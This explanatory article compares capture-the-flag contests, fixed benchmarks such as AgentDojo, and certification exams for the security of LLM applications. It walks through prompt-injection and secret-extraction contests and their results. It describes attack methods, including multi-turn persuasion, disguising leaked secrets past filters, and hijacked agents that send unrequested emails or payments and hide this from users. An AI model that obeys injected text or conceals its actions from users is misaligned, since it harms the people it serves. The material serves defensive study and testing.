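# Capture-the-flag contests and practical exams for the security of LLM applications: what they measure and how they differ from benchmarks

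## What is a capture-the-flag exercise for an LLM application?

A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) is a security test in which participants attack or protect a computer system, and a hidden string of characters, the flag, proves that an attack worked. Organisers first ran CTFs on ordinary software such as web servers, and now also run them on applications built around large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In an LLM exercise, the attacker mostly writes text to try to get the application to do something its operator has forbidden, often to reveal a secret. People enter to learn, compete or earn a certificate. Researchers use the exercises to test whether a defence holds, or how well an AI agent, an LLM that acts on its own through software tools, can attack.

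### The application and its weak point

One example of an LLM application is a telephone company's customer-service chatbot. It is built around a language model, which receives text and writes text in reply. At the start of every conversation, the company gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt, such as to answer only questions about billing. The model can also query a database of customer accounts to tell a customer how much last month's bill was. An output filter checks each reply before it is sent and blocks anything that should stay inside the company, such as another customer's address.

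The LLM application is all of this together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes a model from a system, and its example is also a chatbot, which combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. The distinction matters for testing because a company can strengthen or weaken the application by changing the filter without changing the model.

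No established method guarantees that a model will follow its system prompt or keep the data it can read confidential (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024, *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition*). This is because the company's instructions, the customer's message and the database record all reach the model as text, and a language model has no formal way to tell instructions from data (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *AgentDojo*). Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes an LLM application follow instructions its operator did not intend. In a direct injection, the attacker types the text into the chat. In an indirect injection, the attacker leaves it somewhere the application will later read, such as an email or a web page, and an innocent user may trigger it just by asking for a summary.

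The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten main risks to LLM applications. Prompt injection came first in the August 2026 edition, for the third year in a row, although recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. For that edition, OWASP checked expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity said the two agreed most clearly on another risk, excessive agency, which means giving an application more power to act than is safe. Companies also rarely disclose the vulnerabilities they find in their own products, and deliberate attacks on test systems provide some of the missing information.

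Red teaming is the general name for testing a system by attacking it with permission. A red team might spend two weeks on the telephone company's chatbot and deliver a list of weaknesses. The company can act on the list, but it is hard to score because one team may report ten small leaks and another a single serious one. A capture-the-flag organiser avoids this problem by choosing one outcome in advance and attaching a flag to it.

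### Where capture the flag comes from

The name comes from an outdoor game in which players hunt for a physical flag. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a survey for the European Union's cybersecurity agency, traces the computer security version to DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas that has held a well-known contest since 1996.

The earliest format was attack-and-defence between teams, which grew out of war games in military and hacker circles. A participant described the 2004 DEF CON contest on the Information Security News mailing list. Teams broke into their rivals' servers, copied data strings stored there and submitted them to a scoring system for credit. They also earned credit for keeping their own services safe. The game lasted 36 hours, and the organisers forbade attacks that merely knock a server offline. In current versions, organisers typically award points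 at regular intervals, such as every minute, and usually only while a team's own services remain available, because otherwise the best defence would be to switch the server off.

The second format is named after the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Participants face a board of separate puzzles, each with its own flag and point value. One puzzle may be a flawed web server, another an encrypted message. The Order of the Overflow credits DEF CON with introducing this format too, but the group used to organise the DEF CON contest and is not a neutral source. Janse van Rensburg and Baker examined 22 notable events closely and 879 others statistically, and found that Jeopardy has become the usual format. It is cheaper to run and easier for beginners. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent example, a university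 contest that gave participants 24 hours to solve 17 new puzzles worth 300, 500 or 1,000 points depending on difficulty.

A Jeopardy score reflects how well a team solves the puzzles, because its rivals cannot interfere. In attack-and-defence, the score also depends on which other teams have entered. A very strong team can seize the servers early and secure them so well that weaker teams never manage a successful attack, and their scores of zero then reflect the strength of their opponent as much as their own ability.

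Computer systems competed in capture-the-flag contests well before language models became good at them. In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held what its *Cyber Grand Challenge* page describes as the first all-computer tournament, with seven systems, 96 rounds and nearly $4 million in prizes. One autonomous system, Mayhem, then played against human teams at DEF CON and came last of the 15 entrants, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to Legitimate Business Syndicate's *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016). Ten years later, Tang and colleagues ran AI agents on the same puzzles as the human teams in their contest. The best agent scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place overall, and its model use cost $96.32.

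### A secret in the system prompt

Both the 2016 machines and the 2026 agents attacked conventional software. To make an LLM application the target, an organiser can put a random string in a chatbot's system prompt and instruct the chatbot never to reveal it. Participants then try to extract the string by talking to the chatbot, and submit the exact string to a scoring server as proof that it leaked. The SaTML contest, held at a 2024 academic conference on machine-learning security, used this design and had teams both hide secrets and extract them.

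The string should be random for two reasons. Contest designers have long known that players can guess the rest of a word or joke from part of it, whereas they have to extract all of a random string. Language models also readily make things up, so a chatbot under pressure may produce a convincing password that does not exist, and the participant learns that a password is real only when the server accepts it. The server simply compares the two strings, so no judge has to decide whether a reply was harmful enough to count.

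For the telephone company, the string stands in for a customer's private data. This works well for leaks but less well for other failures. For example, an attacker might talk a chatbot into granting an undeserved refund, which is a serious failure even though the chatbot discloses nothing. An organiser can program the system to release a flag when such a refund goes through, but only if they have thought of that failure in advance.

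### The fixed benchmark

AI researchers more often measure security with a fixed benchmark, which tests every system on the same items and scores them all by the same rule. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, is one such benchmark for prompt injection.

AgentDojo consists of four simulated settings: an office workspace with email and a calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has user tasks, which are honest requests, and injection tasks, which are things an attacker wants. In one banking case the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants money sent to an account of his own and has planted text in data that the agent will read. The designers paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks, Slack 21 and 5, travel 20 and 7, and banking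 16 and 9, which gives

(40 × 6) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) + (16 × 9) = 629 security cases.

After each run a short program examines the simulated world to see whether the money moved or the email went out. The designers could have asked a second language model to judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. The main result is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = cases in which the attacker's goal was met ÷ all security cases.

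Two other figures go with it: the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, and the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects. They are needed because an agent that does nothing can never be hijacked. Attack-and-defence contests require servers to stay up for the same reason. In the original 2024 tests, the models solved fewer than 66 per cent of user tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Adding a detector for injected text cut the attack success rate to 8 per cent.

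AgentDojo's designers made the framework open to new tasks, attacks and defences. They argued that anyone can easily build a defence against a particular known attack, and that a serious test needs adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the target behaves. The US AI Safety Institute extended the framework for a joint exercise with its British counterpart, according to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page. Whether a study uses a fixed benchmark depends on what the researchers keep constant. For *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), researchers ran 13 models from six providers on the same four settings and judged them all by identical procedures. They could therefore compare the 13 results, which they could not have done if a different attacker had worked on each model.

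### Three things under test

A contest on LLM applications may test at least three things: a person's skill, the strength of a defence, and an AI agent's ability to attack. Suppose ten participants each attack the same five chatbots. The organiser draws a grid with a row for each participant and a column for each chatbot, and writes 1 wherever a participant captured the flag and 0 elsewhere. The total of each row is that participant's score, and the total of each column is the number of participants who broke that chatbot, so a low column total is evidence that the defence is strong. If one of the participants is an AI agent, its row total measures how well it attacks.

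All three results come from the same fifty ones and zeros, so they are easy to confuse. A participant who captured all five flags may be an expert or may have faced five weak chatbots, just as a chatbot that nobody broke may be strong or may have faced ten beginners who gave up early. Each total can be interpreted only by considering who or what was on the other side, which newspaper reports that "the AI was hacked" or that "the hackers won" usually leave out.

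The term "LLM CTF" can refer to a contest in which a language model is the target or one in which it is the attacker. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, study the second kind, with students using language models to solve ordinary security puzzles. The paper also notes that when a person and a model work together, the final flag alone cannot show which of them deserves the credit. The total score therefore measures their joint performance, not that of either one separately.

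### What makes a score worth believing

Testing specialists describe these problems with the terms "construct" and "validity". The construct is the skill or property a test is meant to measure, which for a driving test is the ability to drive safely on public roads. Validity is how well the evidence supports the interpretation of a score. If the examiner never leaves an empty car park, a pass is good evidence that the candidate can steer and brake but poor evidence that she can join a motorway. Validity therefore has to be judged separately for each conclusion someone draws from a result.

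Reliability is how consistent a candidate's score would be if the test were repeated. If the candidate could pass or fail depending on the day or the examiner, the result depends too much on luck. But a repeatable result may still measure the wrong thing, as it would if an examiner awarded licences by height.

AgentDojo provides a real example of the validity problem. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues offer the explanation that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when an injection succeeded in redirecting them, just as they failed at the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore result from either a strong defence or a lack of capability, so a buyer could mistake an incapable model for a secure one.

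A third kind of test, the practical exam, certifies a person's skill. The candidate works on live systems within a time limit and usually writes a report. The table shows the typical form of contests, benchmarks and practical exams.

| | Contest | Practical exam | Fixed benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what is tested | People or teams; in some events also defences or AI agents | One candidate | A model, an AI agent or a defence |
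| What stays fixed | The rules and, in Jeopardy, the puzzles; participants choose their attacks | The time limit and the pass mark; the candidate chooses the attacks | The test items and the scoring rule |
| What counts as success | A flag that the scoring server accepts; in attack-and-defence, also keeping one's own services safe | Enough points to pass, usually with a written report | A program's check of each case, turned into a rate over all cases |
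| What the result is used for | Ranking, prizes, training and research data | A certificate for employers and clients | Comparing systems or versions of one system |

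## How is a capture-the-flag contest for an LLM application built?

A contest organiser has to decide who builds the defences, how attackers reach the application, what counts as a break and how many tries each team gets. The 2024 SaTML contest is the best-documented example, because its organisers, Debenedetti and colleagues, published the full rules, the software and the attackers' chats with the chatbots. Teams built defences in one phase and attacked them in the next. A team could enter either phase or both, and received $20 of credit to spend on the language models.

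### Building a defence

The secret, six random letters and digits, stood in the system prompt after a general instruction to be helpful and honest. The defending team then added up to three parts of its own:

- a defence prompt, which gave the model further instructions, such as never to discuss the secret
- a Python filter, a short program that received each reply along with the secret and could change or delete any part of the reply
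- an LLM filter, a second request to a language model, which checked or rewrote the reply.

Only the prompt was compulsory, and each part was limited to 512 characters. If an attacker talked the chatbot into printing the secret, the Python filter might remove its six characters, and the LLM filter might then replace the whole reply with a refusal before the attacker saw it. Teams chose which filter ran first. They could submit one defence for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and one for Meta's Llama-2 70B. They could not retrain either model, so the contest did not test defences that work through training.

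### The utility test

The organisers tested each defence on questions from two benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects) and ARB (a set of harder reasoning problems), to exclude chatbots that protect the secret by refusing every request. Teams could practise on a slightly different sample of questions. The pass mark was lenient enough that any defence that did not interfere with normal conversation should have passed easily.

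The organisers also inspected the defences and held test conversations, because a team might tune its chatbot to the exam questions and make it worse at everything else. They could disqualify a chatbot that gave very short answers, used unnatural language or stopped answering after a certain number of messages. They also banned teams from using the LLM filter to answer the user's questions in place of the chatbot, because the user would then no longer be talking to the model that knew the secret.

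Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, of which 44 passed. The test was pass or fail, so a defence that made answers slightly worse counted the same as one that did no harm. Exam questions also rarely resemble the requests that an overly strict defence is most likely to block by mistake, such as a customer asking how to reset her own password.

### The attack phase

Attackers began with reconnaissance, in which they could chat with any accepted defence as much as they liked while it held practice secrets. In the scored phase, which overlapped with reconnaissance, each defence held one fixed secret. A team had ten guesses at each secret and lost points for each extra chat it opened. These rules rewarded teams that worked out an attack during reconnaissance and then needed few tries to carry it out.

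Ten guesses are worth almost nothing without a leak. With 26 capital letters, 26 small letters and 10 digits to choose from, there are

62⁶ ≈ 57 billion

possible secrets. Ten guesses may be too few even for an attacker who has extracted nearly everything. If the secret consists of six letters and the attacker knows them all but cannot tell which are capitals, 2⁶ = 64 possibilities remain. Two of the three winning defence teams used filters that scrambled or removed the capitalisation of replies.

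All three winning defence teams also put decoys, or false secrets, in the system prompt. Attackers could waste guesses on them, but the decoys never changed, so attackers learned to recognise them. Certain filters responded differently when the true secret appeared, which let some attackers confirm it without spending a guess. Two of the three teams also won attack prizes. Many participants correctly assumed that other teams would build defences like their own.

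### What the SaTML data show

The contest had 163 registered teams, of which 65 attacked and 35 broke at least one defence. Together they broke all 44 defences. Of the 137,063 chats in the attack phase, 5,461 (4 per cent) succeeded.

The 4 per cent makes the defences look stronger than they were, because it counts every exploratory chat as a failure. On average, a team opened about 116 chats with each defence it attacked. The published data contain 1,186 pairs of a team and a defence it attacked, and in 610 of them (51 per cent) the team had at least one successful chat. The 51 per cent figure is more relevant to a company that wants to know whether a persistent attacker will eventually get in.

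The 65 teams and 44 defences could have formed 2,860 pairs, and more than half were never tried. The organisers ranked defences mainly by how few teams had broken them, so a defence could rank well partly because few teams had attacked it.

Successful chats tended to be longer. Among them, 15.0 per cent had four or more attacker messages, compared with 5.8 per cent of failed chats. About 10 per cent of chats of this length succeeded, compared with 3 per cent of chats with a single message. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that security benchmarks limited to one message are inadequate. The figures alone do not prove that length caused success, since an attacker who is making progress has a reason to continue, and two-thirds of successful chats contained only one message. But winning attackers reported using longer conversations deliberately, which supports the organisers' conclusion.

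As in AgentDojo, a weaker model could look more secure. Six of the seven best defences ran on Llama-2, although GPT-3.5 was better at following instructions. Hestia, one of the winning teams, explained that GPT-3.5 was harder to trick than Llama-2, but once tricked, it could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret from the filters. Llama-2 could usually make only slight changes to the secret, which the filters caught.

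The organisers say their data are limited mainly because the contest covers only one kind of task, extracting a secret, and because many of the attacks and defences work only for six-character strings. This made the defenders' job unusually easy in one respect, since they knew exactly which characters to look for. A telephone company has to keep each customer's address and billing history from every other customer, and it is far harder to write a filter for that information. The filters' failure is therefore a warning for real applications, but the relative success of decoys may not carry over to them.

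### Levels set by the organisers

Organisers can also write the defences themselves and arrange them as levels, as HackAPrompt did in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten challenges based on common applications, such as a translation bot. Each contestant's text went into a fixed template, and the contestant tried to make the model print either a set phrase or a hidden key. A program could check for either output, and neither was harmful. More than 2,800 people took part and wrote over 600,000 prompts.

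Everyone faced the same ten challenges, so the organisers could compare contestants directly, which is harder when teams choose among 44 defences of very different quality. But a challenge cannot help tell contestants apart if everyone solves it or nobody does. The organisers had followed current best practice and believed their prompts were robust, yet contestants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days. Nobody ever solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis as input and may have no solution. Contestants could also send only one message per attempt, so the contest did not test the longer conversations that worked well at SaTML.

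In HackAPrompt, the success rate also depended heavily on which attempts were counted. Contestants could experiment in a playground before submitting their best prompts for a score. On the same challenges, 7.7 per cent of playground prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2 per cent of scored submissions.

Gandalf, an online game from the security company Lakera, also uses levels. The player has to extract a password from a chatbot to reach the next level, where the defence is stronger. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people have played the game since May 2023. In autumn 2024 the researchers ran a special version as an experiment with 15,448 players. They randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: an open-ended chatbot, a chatbot restricted to certain topics or a tool for summarising text.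 They also randomised the order of three of the defences for each player.

Teams at SaTML chose their own targets, so the best attackers could all go after the same defence and make it look weak. Random assignment spreads strong and weak players evenly across targets, so a difference in results is more likely to come from the target. In the randomised experiment, players got less far against applications with a narrower purpose. With GPT-4 as the model, they solved an average of 1.73 levels against the open-ended chatbot, 1.37 against the topic chatbot and 1.28 against the summariser.

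Pfister and colleagues measure security by the attacker, with the attacker failure rate:

attacker failure rate = attackers who never succeed ÷ all attackers.

This avoids the problem with SaTML's 4 per cent, because ten failed attempts followed by a success count as one successful attacker. One weakness is that a player who gives up after two messages counts the same as one who tries all evening.

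Unlike a benchmark of unconnected prompts, the game records whole sessions, so the researchers could also test a defence that locks players out after three suspicious prompts. With all the defences combined, this lockout stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past them when they judged each prompt separately.

The experiment also measured utility in finer detail than SaTML's pass mark. The researchers sent each defence 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones, legitimate requests written to trigger false alarms. Most defences let through very different shares of the two sets, so a defence that passes a test on ordinary questions may still frustrate real customers. Instructions in the system prompt could also shorten replies without blocking anything, which a count of refusals would not show. Like SaTML, though, Gandalf tests only whether a chatbot can keep a password. The researchers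 also warn against using it to rank types of defence, because they put more work into some than others.

### Attack through an email

In all of these contests the attacker typed directly to the application, except in Gandalf's summariser, which simulated an indirect attack. LLMail-Inject, which Microsoft ran with academic partners between December 2024 and April 2025, was built entirely around indirect injection. Its target was a simulated assistant that reads a user's email, and contestants could reach it only by sending the user an email (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*).

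An attack succeeded if it made the assistant send an email that the user had not asked for, to the right address and with the right content. At the hardest level, that content was a confidential profit forecast from another message in the inbox. The flag was this action rather than a string to submit, and a program could still check it exactly.

The organisers combined four inbox scenarios, five defences and two models, which gives

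4 × 5 × 2 = 40 levels.

This let them change one component and keep the others the same. In a screenshot of the leaderboard, for example, 23 teams had solved one scenario protected by Microsoft's injection detector with Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. Only six had solved the same scenario with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

The design also shows at which stage attacks fail. Contestants wrote 208,095 different prompts over two rounds. About 29,000 made the assistant use its email tool, but only about 3,000 also escaped detection and fully met the attacker's goal. Emails that the defences caught had triggered the tool much more often than emails they missed, perhaps because an email explicit enough to make the model act is also easier to detect. Testing the model or the detector alone would not reveal this pattern. For the second round, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked the earlier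 attacks and close paraphrases of them, and nobody beat all the defences together on the OpenAI model.

Contestants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt whether the email had been detected, whether the tool had run and whether the address and content were right. Few real attackers know this much, but contestants never saw the assistant's reply. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the grand prize winner, who competed as 0xSombra, objected that a real attacker would test on their own account first. The success rate could therefore be higher or lower than in a real attack. Because the contest had a single goal, it also provides little evidence about other kinds of damage, such as deleting files.

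### Defence against prepared attacks

A smaller contest in April 2026, part of the Digital Farabi event at Al-Farabi Kazakh National University in Almaty, used prepared attacks instead of human attackers. According to Innoforce's *AI Security Test CTF Challenge* (2026), contestants wrote filters for a chatbot's input and output and could add up to 500 characters before and after its system prompt. The organisers then ran 18 attacks and 5 safe prompts. The attacks covered three categories, each at three levels of difficulty and in two languages.

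A contestant earned two points for stopping an attack before it reached the model and one for catching a leak in the reply. Letting a safe prompt through earned one point, and blocking it cost one. The maximum was

(18 × 2) + (5 × 1) = 41 points.

Anyone with at least 30 could go on to test their defence with a live model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The penalty for blocking safe prompts serves the same purpose as SaTML's utility test but is much weaker. A filter that blocks every prompt would earn 36 points for the attacks and lose 5 for the safe prompts, and its total of 31 would be enough to qualify. SaTML would have rejected it. More safe prompts or a larger penalty could have prevented such a filter from qualifying.

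In the first stage, every defence faces the same attacks, so the scores are easy to compare and a student can take part without an internet connection. This makes the stage a fixed benchmark inside a contest, without adaptive attacks. All 44 SaTML defences had also passed a screening test, but people who could adapt their attacks broke every one.

### Agents with tools

The newest contests target AI agents. In October 2026 the security company Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a platform for public red-teaming contests, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the prizes and that new attack scenarios were to appear weekly until 2 November.

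The organiser can now measure whether an attacker can make an agent do damage, while SaTML could only measure whether a chatbot leaked a string. But success is harder to define. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest with 41 scenarios. A program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The second check requires judgement, unlike checking for a leaked random string.

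Agents also make the contest riskier to run. Gray Swan builds simulated environments, tests whether an agent could escape from them and monitors what the agents do. The rules require a human to direct each agent, and anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent is banned. These precautions keep the tests away from real accounts and customers, but a simulated bank or inbox may lack quirks that an attacker would exploit in a real one.

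Setting up an attack also takes more technical skill than it did when the target was a chatbot. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The best performer on the original Arena, which opened in September 2024, was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. If fewer such people take part, their absence may partly explain a low success rate. Fredrikson still thinks a student with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena has beginners' challenges that stay open between the main contests.

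### The models under attack

Most of the detailed public data come from models that are now several generations old.

| Contest | When | Models attacked |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | 2023 | GPT-3, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), FlanT5-XXL |
| SaTML | 2024 | GPT-3.5, Llama-2 70B |
| Gandalf experiment | October to November 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4 |
| LLMail-Inject | December 2024 to April 2025 | Phi-3-medium, GPT-4o-mini |
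| Digital Farabi, live stage | April 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gray Swan's relaunched Arena | October to November 2026 | Leading AI companies' models, with their safeguards on |

AI companies have made their models substantially harder to break since the first Arena contest in 2024. Fredrikson said that attackers broke some open models from Chinese companies within minutes in that contest, and that skilled attackers could usually break even the best-protected models within about a day. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attackers broke each of the 13 recent models at least once, but succeeded in only 0.5 to 8.5 per cent of attempts, depending on the model.

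In a public test in 2026, described in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) invited anyone to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and try to obtain a file of secrets. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none of them got the file.

Differences in contest design, as well as better models, may explain why this result differs from SaTML's, where every defence fell. Irarrázaval's assistant had instructions not to reply to emails, so attackers learned almost nothing from a failed attempt, and they sent only about three emails each on average. At SaTML, attackers could read every reply and averaged more than a hundred chats with each defence they tried. Irarrázaval also found that when the assistant processed emails in batches, a few obvious attacks at the start made it more suspicious of the rest, and he had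 to change the setup. He suspects that a smaller or less capable model would have done worse.

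## What does a practical certification exam ask of a candidate?

Some practical exams give each candidate a whole simulated company to attack instead of a single chatbot, and require a written report as well as flags. They require the report because a company that hires a security tester needs to understand the attack in order to fix the weakness and check that the fix works. Contest organisers can rank hundreds of attackers without such an explanation.

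### OffSec's 24-hour exam

The OffSec AI Red Teamer exam (OSAI) comes from OffSec, a company that trains and certifies security testers. The first exam date candidates could book was 15 July 2026. The candidate connects to the exam network from her own computer and has 24 hours, including sleep and meals, to break into as much of it as she can while a proctor supervises. She may use notes, any tools and AI.

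According to OffSec's exam guide, the network has ten machines. Six form two attack chains of three each. The first machine in each chain is reachable from outside the network, and the candidate has to break into it to reach the rest. Both chains lead to the same domain controller, the server that manages accounts and permissions across a company's network. Once inside by either route, the candidate can also reach a separate machine with an AI weakness. The remaining two machines are deliberately not vulnerable.

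In a Jeopardy contest, a participant who cannot solve one puzzle moves on to the next. An OSAI candidate who cannot break into either entry machine cannot attack the others, so her result doesn't measure how well she would have done on them. The second chain limits this problem, because a candidate stuck in one can still reach the domain controller and the separate AI machine through the other.

OffSec included the two secure machines for realism. A professional tester has to decide when a system is secure and move on, whereas a player stuck on a contest puzzle has a reason to keep trying because the puzzle normally has a solution. Candidates know in advance that exactly two machines are secure. These machines carry no points, and OffSec mentions no penalty for reporting a false weakness in one, so a candidate who misjudges one mainly loses time.

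OffSec divides its targets into AI and traditional ones but does not state the number of each. The maximum score is 100 points, and 75 is a pass. The point values add up to 100 only if four of the six machines in the chains are AI targets. With the separate host, which is also an AI target, that makes five AI machines, two traditional machines and the domain controller.

An exam with an AI target may also require some ordinary intrusion. In the OSAI report template from OffSec (2026), every flag is a file stored on the target machine, and the candidate must add a screenshot that proves access to that machine. Persuading a chatbot to reveal its system prompt would not by itself produce the flag, whereas at SaTML an attacker needed only a leaked string. The template also has a section for privilege escalation, the conventional skill of turning a limited account into a more powerful one.

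The AI weakness may also be outside the language model. OffSec's syllabus (2026) lists eleven modules in the course that prepares candidates. Five cover parts of LLM applications: single agents, groups of agents, the tools they use, the document collections they search, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Another covers tampering with components such as datasets and model files before a company installs them, and one covers the servers and cloud platforms that run models. The other four are an introduction, reconnaissance, threat modelling and a final exercise. OffSec does not say which of these topics appear in the exam.

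### What the report adds to a flag

When the attack phase ends, the candidate has another 24 hours to submit a report. For each machine, she must record every step, command and script, with the resulting output and screenshots, so that a competent reader could repeat the attack by copying and pasting. The report also needs an overview that nontechnical managers can understand. If she used someone else's attack program, she must link to it or include the code, and explain any changes she made.

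A flag shows that an attack worked but not how. Suppose a tester extracts a customer's address from the telephone company's chatbot. The address shows that the company has a problem, but with the tester's exact messages, the company can also repeat the attack, find out why the output filter missed the address and test the repair.

OffSec also intends the report to show that the candidate fully understands red-team methods. The report is weaker evidence of that, because a candidate who succeeded by trial and error could still record the successful steps accurately. The required overview of the weaknesses gives a marker a better chance of telling whether the candidate understood the methods.

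Attacks on language models are also harder to repeat than attacks on ordinary software. Ordinary software usually gives the same result when a command is repeated, but a model may refuse a prompt that it followed an hour earlier. OffSec asks for the prompts and the other steps of the conversation, but gives no rule for an attack that works only some of the time.

The points for each machine depend on both the flag and the report, and OffSec warns that insufficient documentation will lead to "reduced or zero points". A candidate who captures a flag but forgets an essential screenshot can therefore lose points, and she cannot send the screenshot later. The exam guide has no scale of deductions, so she cannot work out how many points she will lose for a particular omission. If she misses the deadline for the report, she fails the whole exam.

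A candidate can fail because of a poor report. ctflover (2025) captured 13 of 14 flags on the first attempt at an exam in conventional network attacks from Hack The Box, another security-training company, but failed because the report was badly structured.

If a candidate breaks into a network but fails the exam because of a poor report, an employer who sees only the result might wrongly conclude that the candidate could not break in. But a tester who cannot explain a weakness is of limited use to a client, and Hack The Box's *Create awesome HTB Academy certification reports using SysReptor* (2023) describes the report as the end goal of a technical assessment. Requiring both skills is reasonable if the certificate is meant for professional testers, but it makes a failure harder to interpret, especially when the candidate receives only a pass or fail, as in OSAI.

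TCM Security's *Practical AI Pentest Associate* has no flags. The candidate has to exploit an agentic AI application and write a detailed report, and TCM Security tells candidates the exam is "not a CTF". The exam can therefore include failures that are hard to mark with a flag, such as the telephone company's undeserved refund, but it loses the automatic check that flags make possible.

### Three other designs

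Exams with similar titles can differ greatly in what the candidate does.

| | OSAI | COAE | AIRTP+ | COASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | OffSec | Hack The Box | Learn Prompting | EC-Council |
| Time | 24 hours, then 24 hours for the report | 7 days | 24 hours | 6 hours |
| Tasks | Eight scored machines in a network of ten | Seven flags on three hosts | Questions and practical challenges | 65 multiple-choice questions and 5 practical ones |
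| Written report | Yes | Yes, with advice on repairs | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Main subject | AI systems inside a company network | LLM applications and other machine-learning systems | Language models and their defences | AI security in general, including governance |

Hack The Box launched its Certified Offensive AI Expert exam (COAE) on 2 April 2026. The company's announcement, *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026), describes a full assessment of a simulated corporate environment. The report template, Hack The Box's *AI Security Assessment* (2026), has space for seven flags: three on a fictional company's main website, one on an unreleased server that connects AI models to outside tools, and three in an environment where the fictional company tries out its AI products.

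To pass, the candidate must write a "commercial-grade" report, according to Hack The Box's *Introducing the new HTB Certified Offensive AI Expert (HTB COAE)*. For each weakness, the template has fields for the root cause, the impact, a severity score, a walkthrough of the attack, and short-, medium- and long-term fixes. OffSec's template has no section for fixes. COAE therefore tests more of a consultant's work, since the telephone company would want to know what to change as well as how the tester got in. Hack The Box also doesn't accept theoretical attacks or unverified results from automated scanners.

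COAE covers language models, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and adversarial machine learning, which includes making small, calculated changes to an image so that a model misidentifies it. Belt, a security tester who earned the certificate, writes in *Retex* that the mathematics behind such image attacks was the hardest part of the preparatory course, while his existing skills carried over well to LLM applications. The template lists no domain controller or chain of office machines, so conventional network intrusion appears to matter less than in OSAI. Hack The Box does not publish how many of the seven flags depend on a language model.

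Belt also points out that nobody supervises COAE candidates during the seven days. The longer period is closer to a real assignment and leaves time for a fuller report. But Hack The Box can be less sure than OffSec that candidates did the work themselves. A good report doesn't prove that they did, because a helper could supply the explanation along with the flag.

The AIRTP+ exam, from HackAPrompt's organiser Learn Prompting, concentrates on the language model. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming Professional Certification (AIRTP+)* lists three topics: prompt injection, defences, and jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its developer's rules. Candidates answer questions and attack real AI systems over 24 continuous hours. None of the listed topics requires them to break into a server, so the certificate is more relevant to testing a chatbot's behaviour than to finding out how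 far an intruder could get from the chatbot into the company's network. Learn Prompting does not state the number of questions, the pass mark or how the marks divide between questions and attacks.

EC-Council, another certification company, calls its Certified Offensive AI Security Professional exam (COASP) a "hands-on" credential in EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP)*. Only 5 of the 70 questions are practical, however, according to EC-Council's *Certified Offensive AI Security Professional (COASP) Exam Blueprint*. That is 7 per cent of the questions, although the practical ones may carry more marks and will probably take more time. If a candidate spent two minutes on each of the 65 multiple-choice questions, she would have

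(360 − 130) ÷ 5 = 46 minutes

for each practical one. This may be enough for a single attack but leaves little room for the long search that OSAI and COAE require.

The blueprint gives more exact information about the exam's content than the other issuers give about theirs. Prompt injection has a weight of 10 per cent, attacks on an application's output and memory have 8 per cent, and agent hijacking has another 8 per cent. These are the three topics closest to LLM applications, and together they make up about a quarter of the exam. Supply-chain attacks have the largest single weight, at 15 per cent, and governance and defence together have 16 per cent. Ordinary network intrusion is not a separate topic.

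Multiple-choice questions let EC-Council cover eleven topics in six hours, and scoring them doesn't depend on the marker's judgement. But a candidate may recognise the right description of an attack without being able to carry it out. COASP has only one practical question in each of the five main subject areas, so it provides little direct evidence that a candidate can carry out attacks.

### What the issuers do not publish

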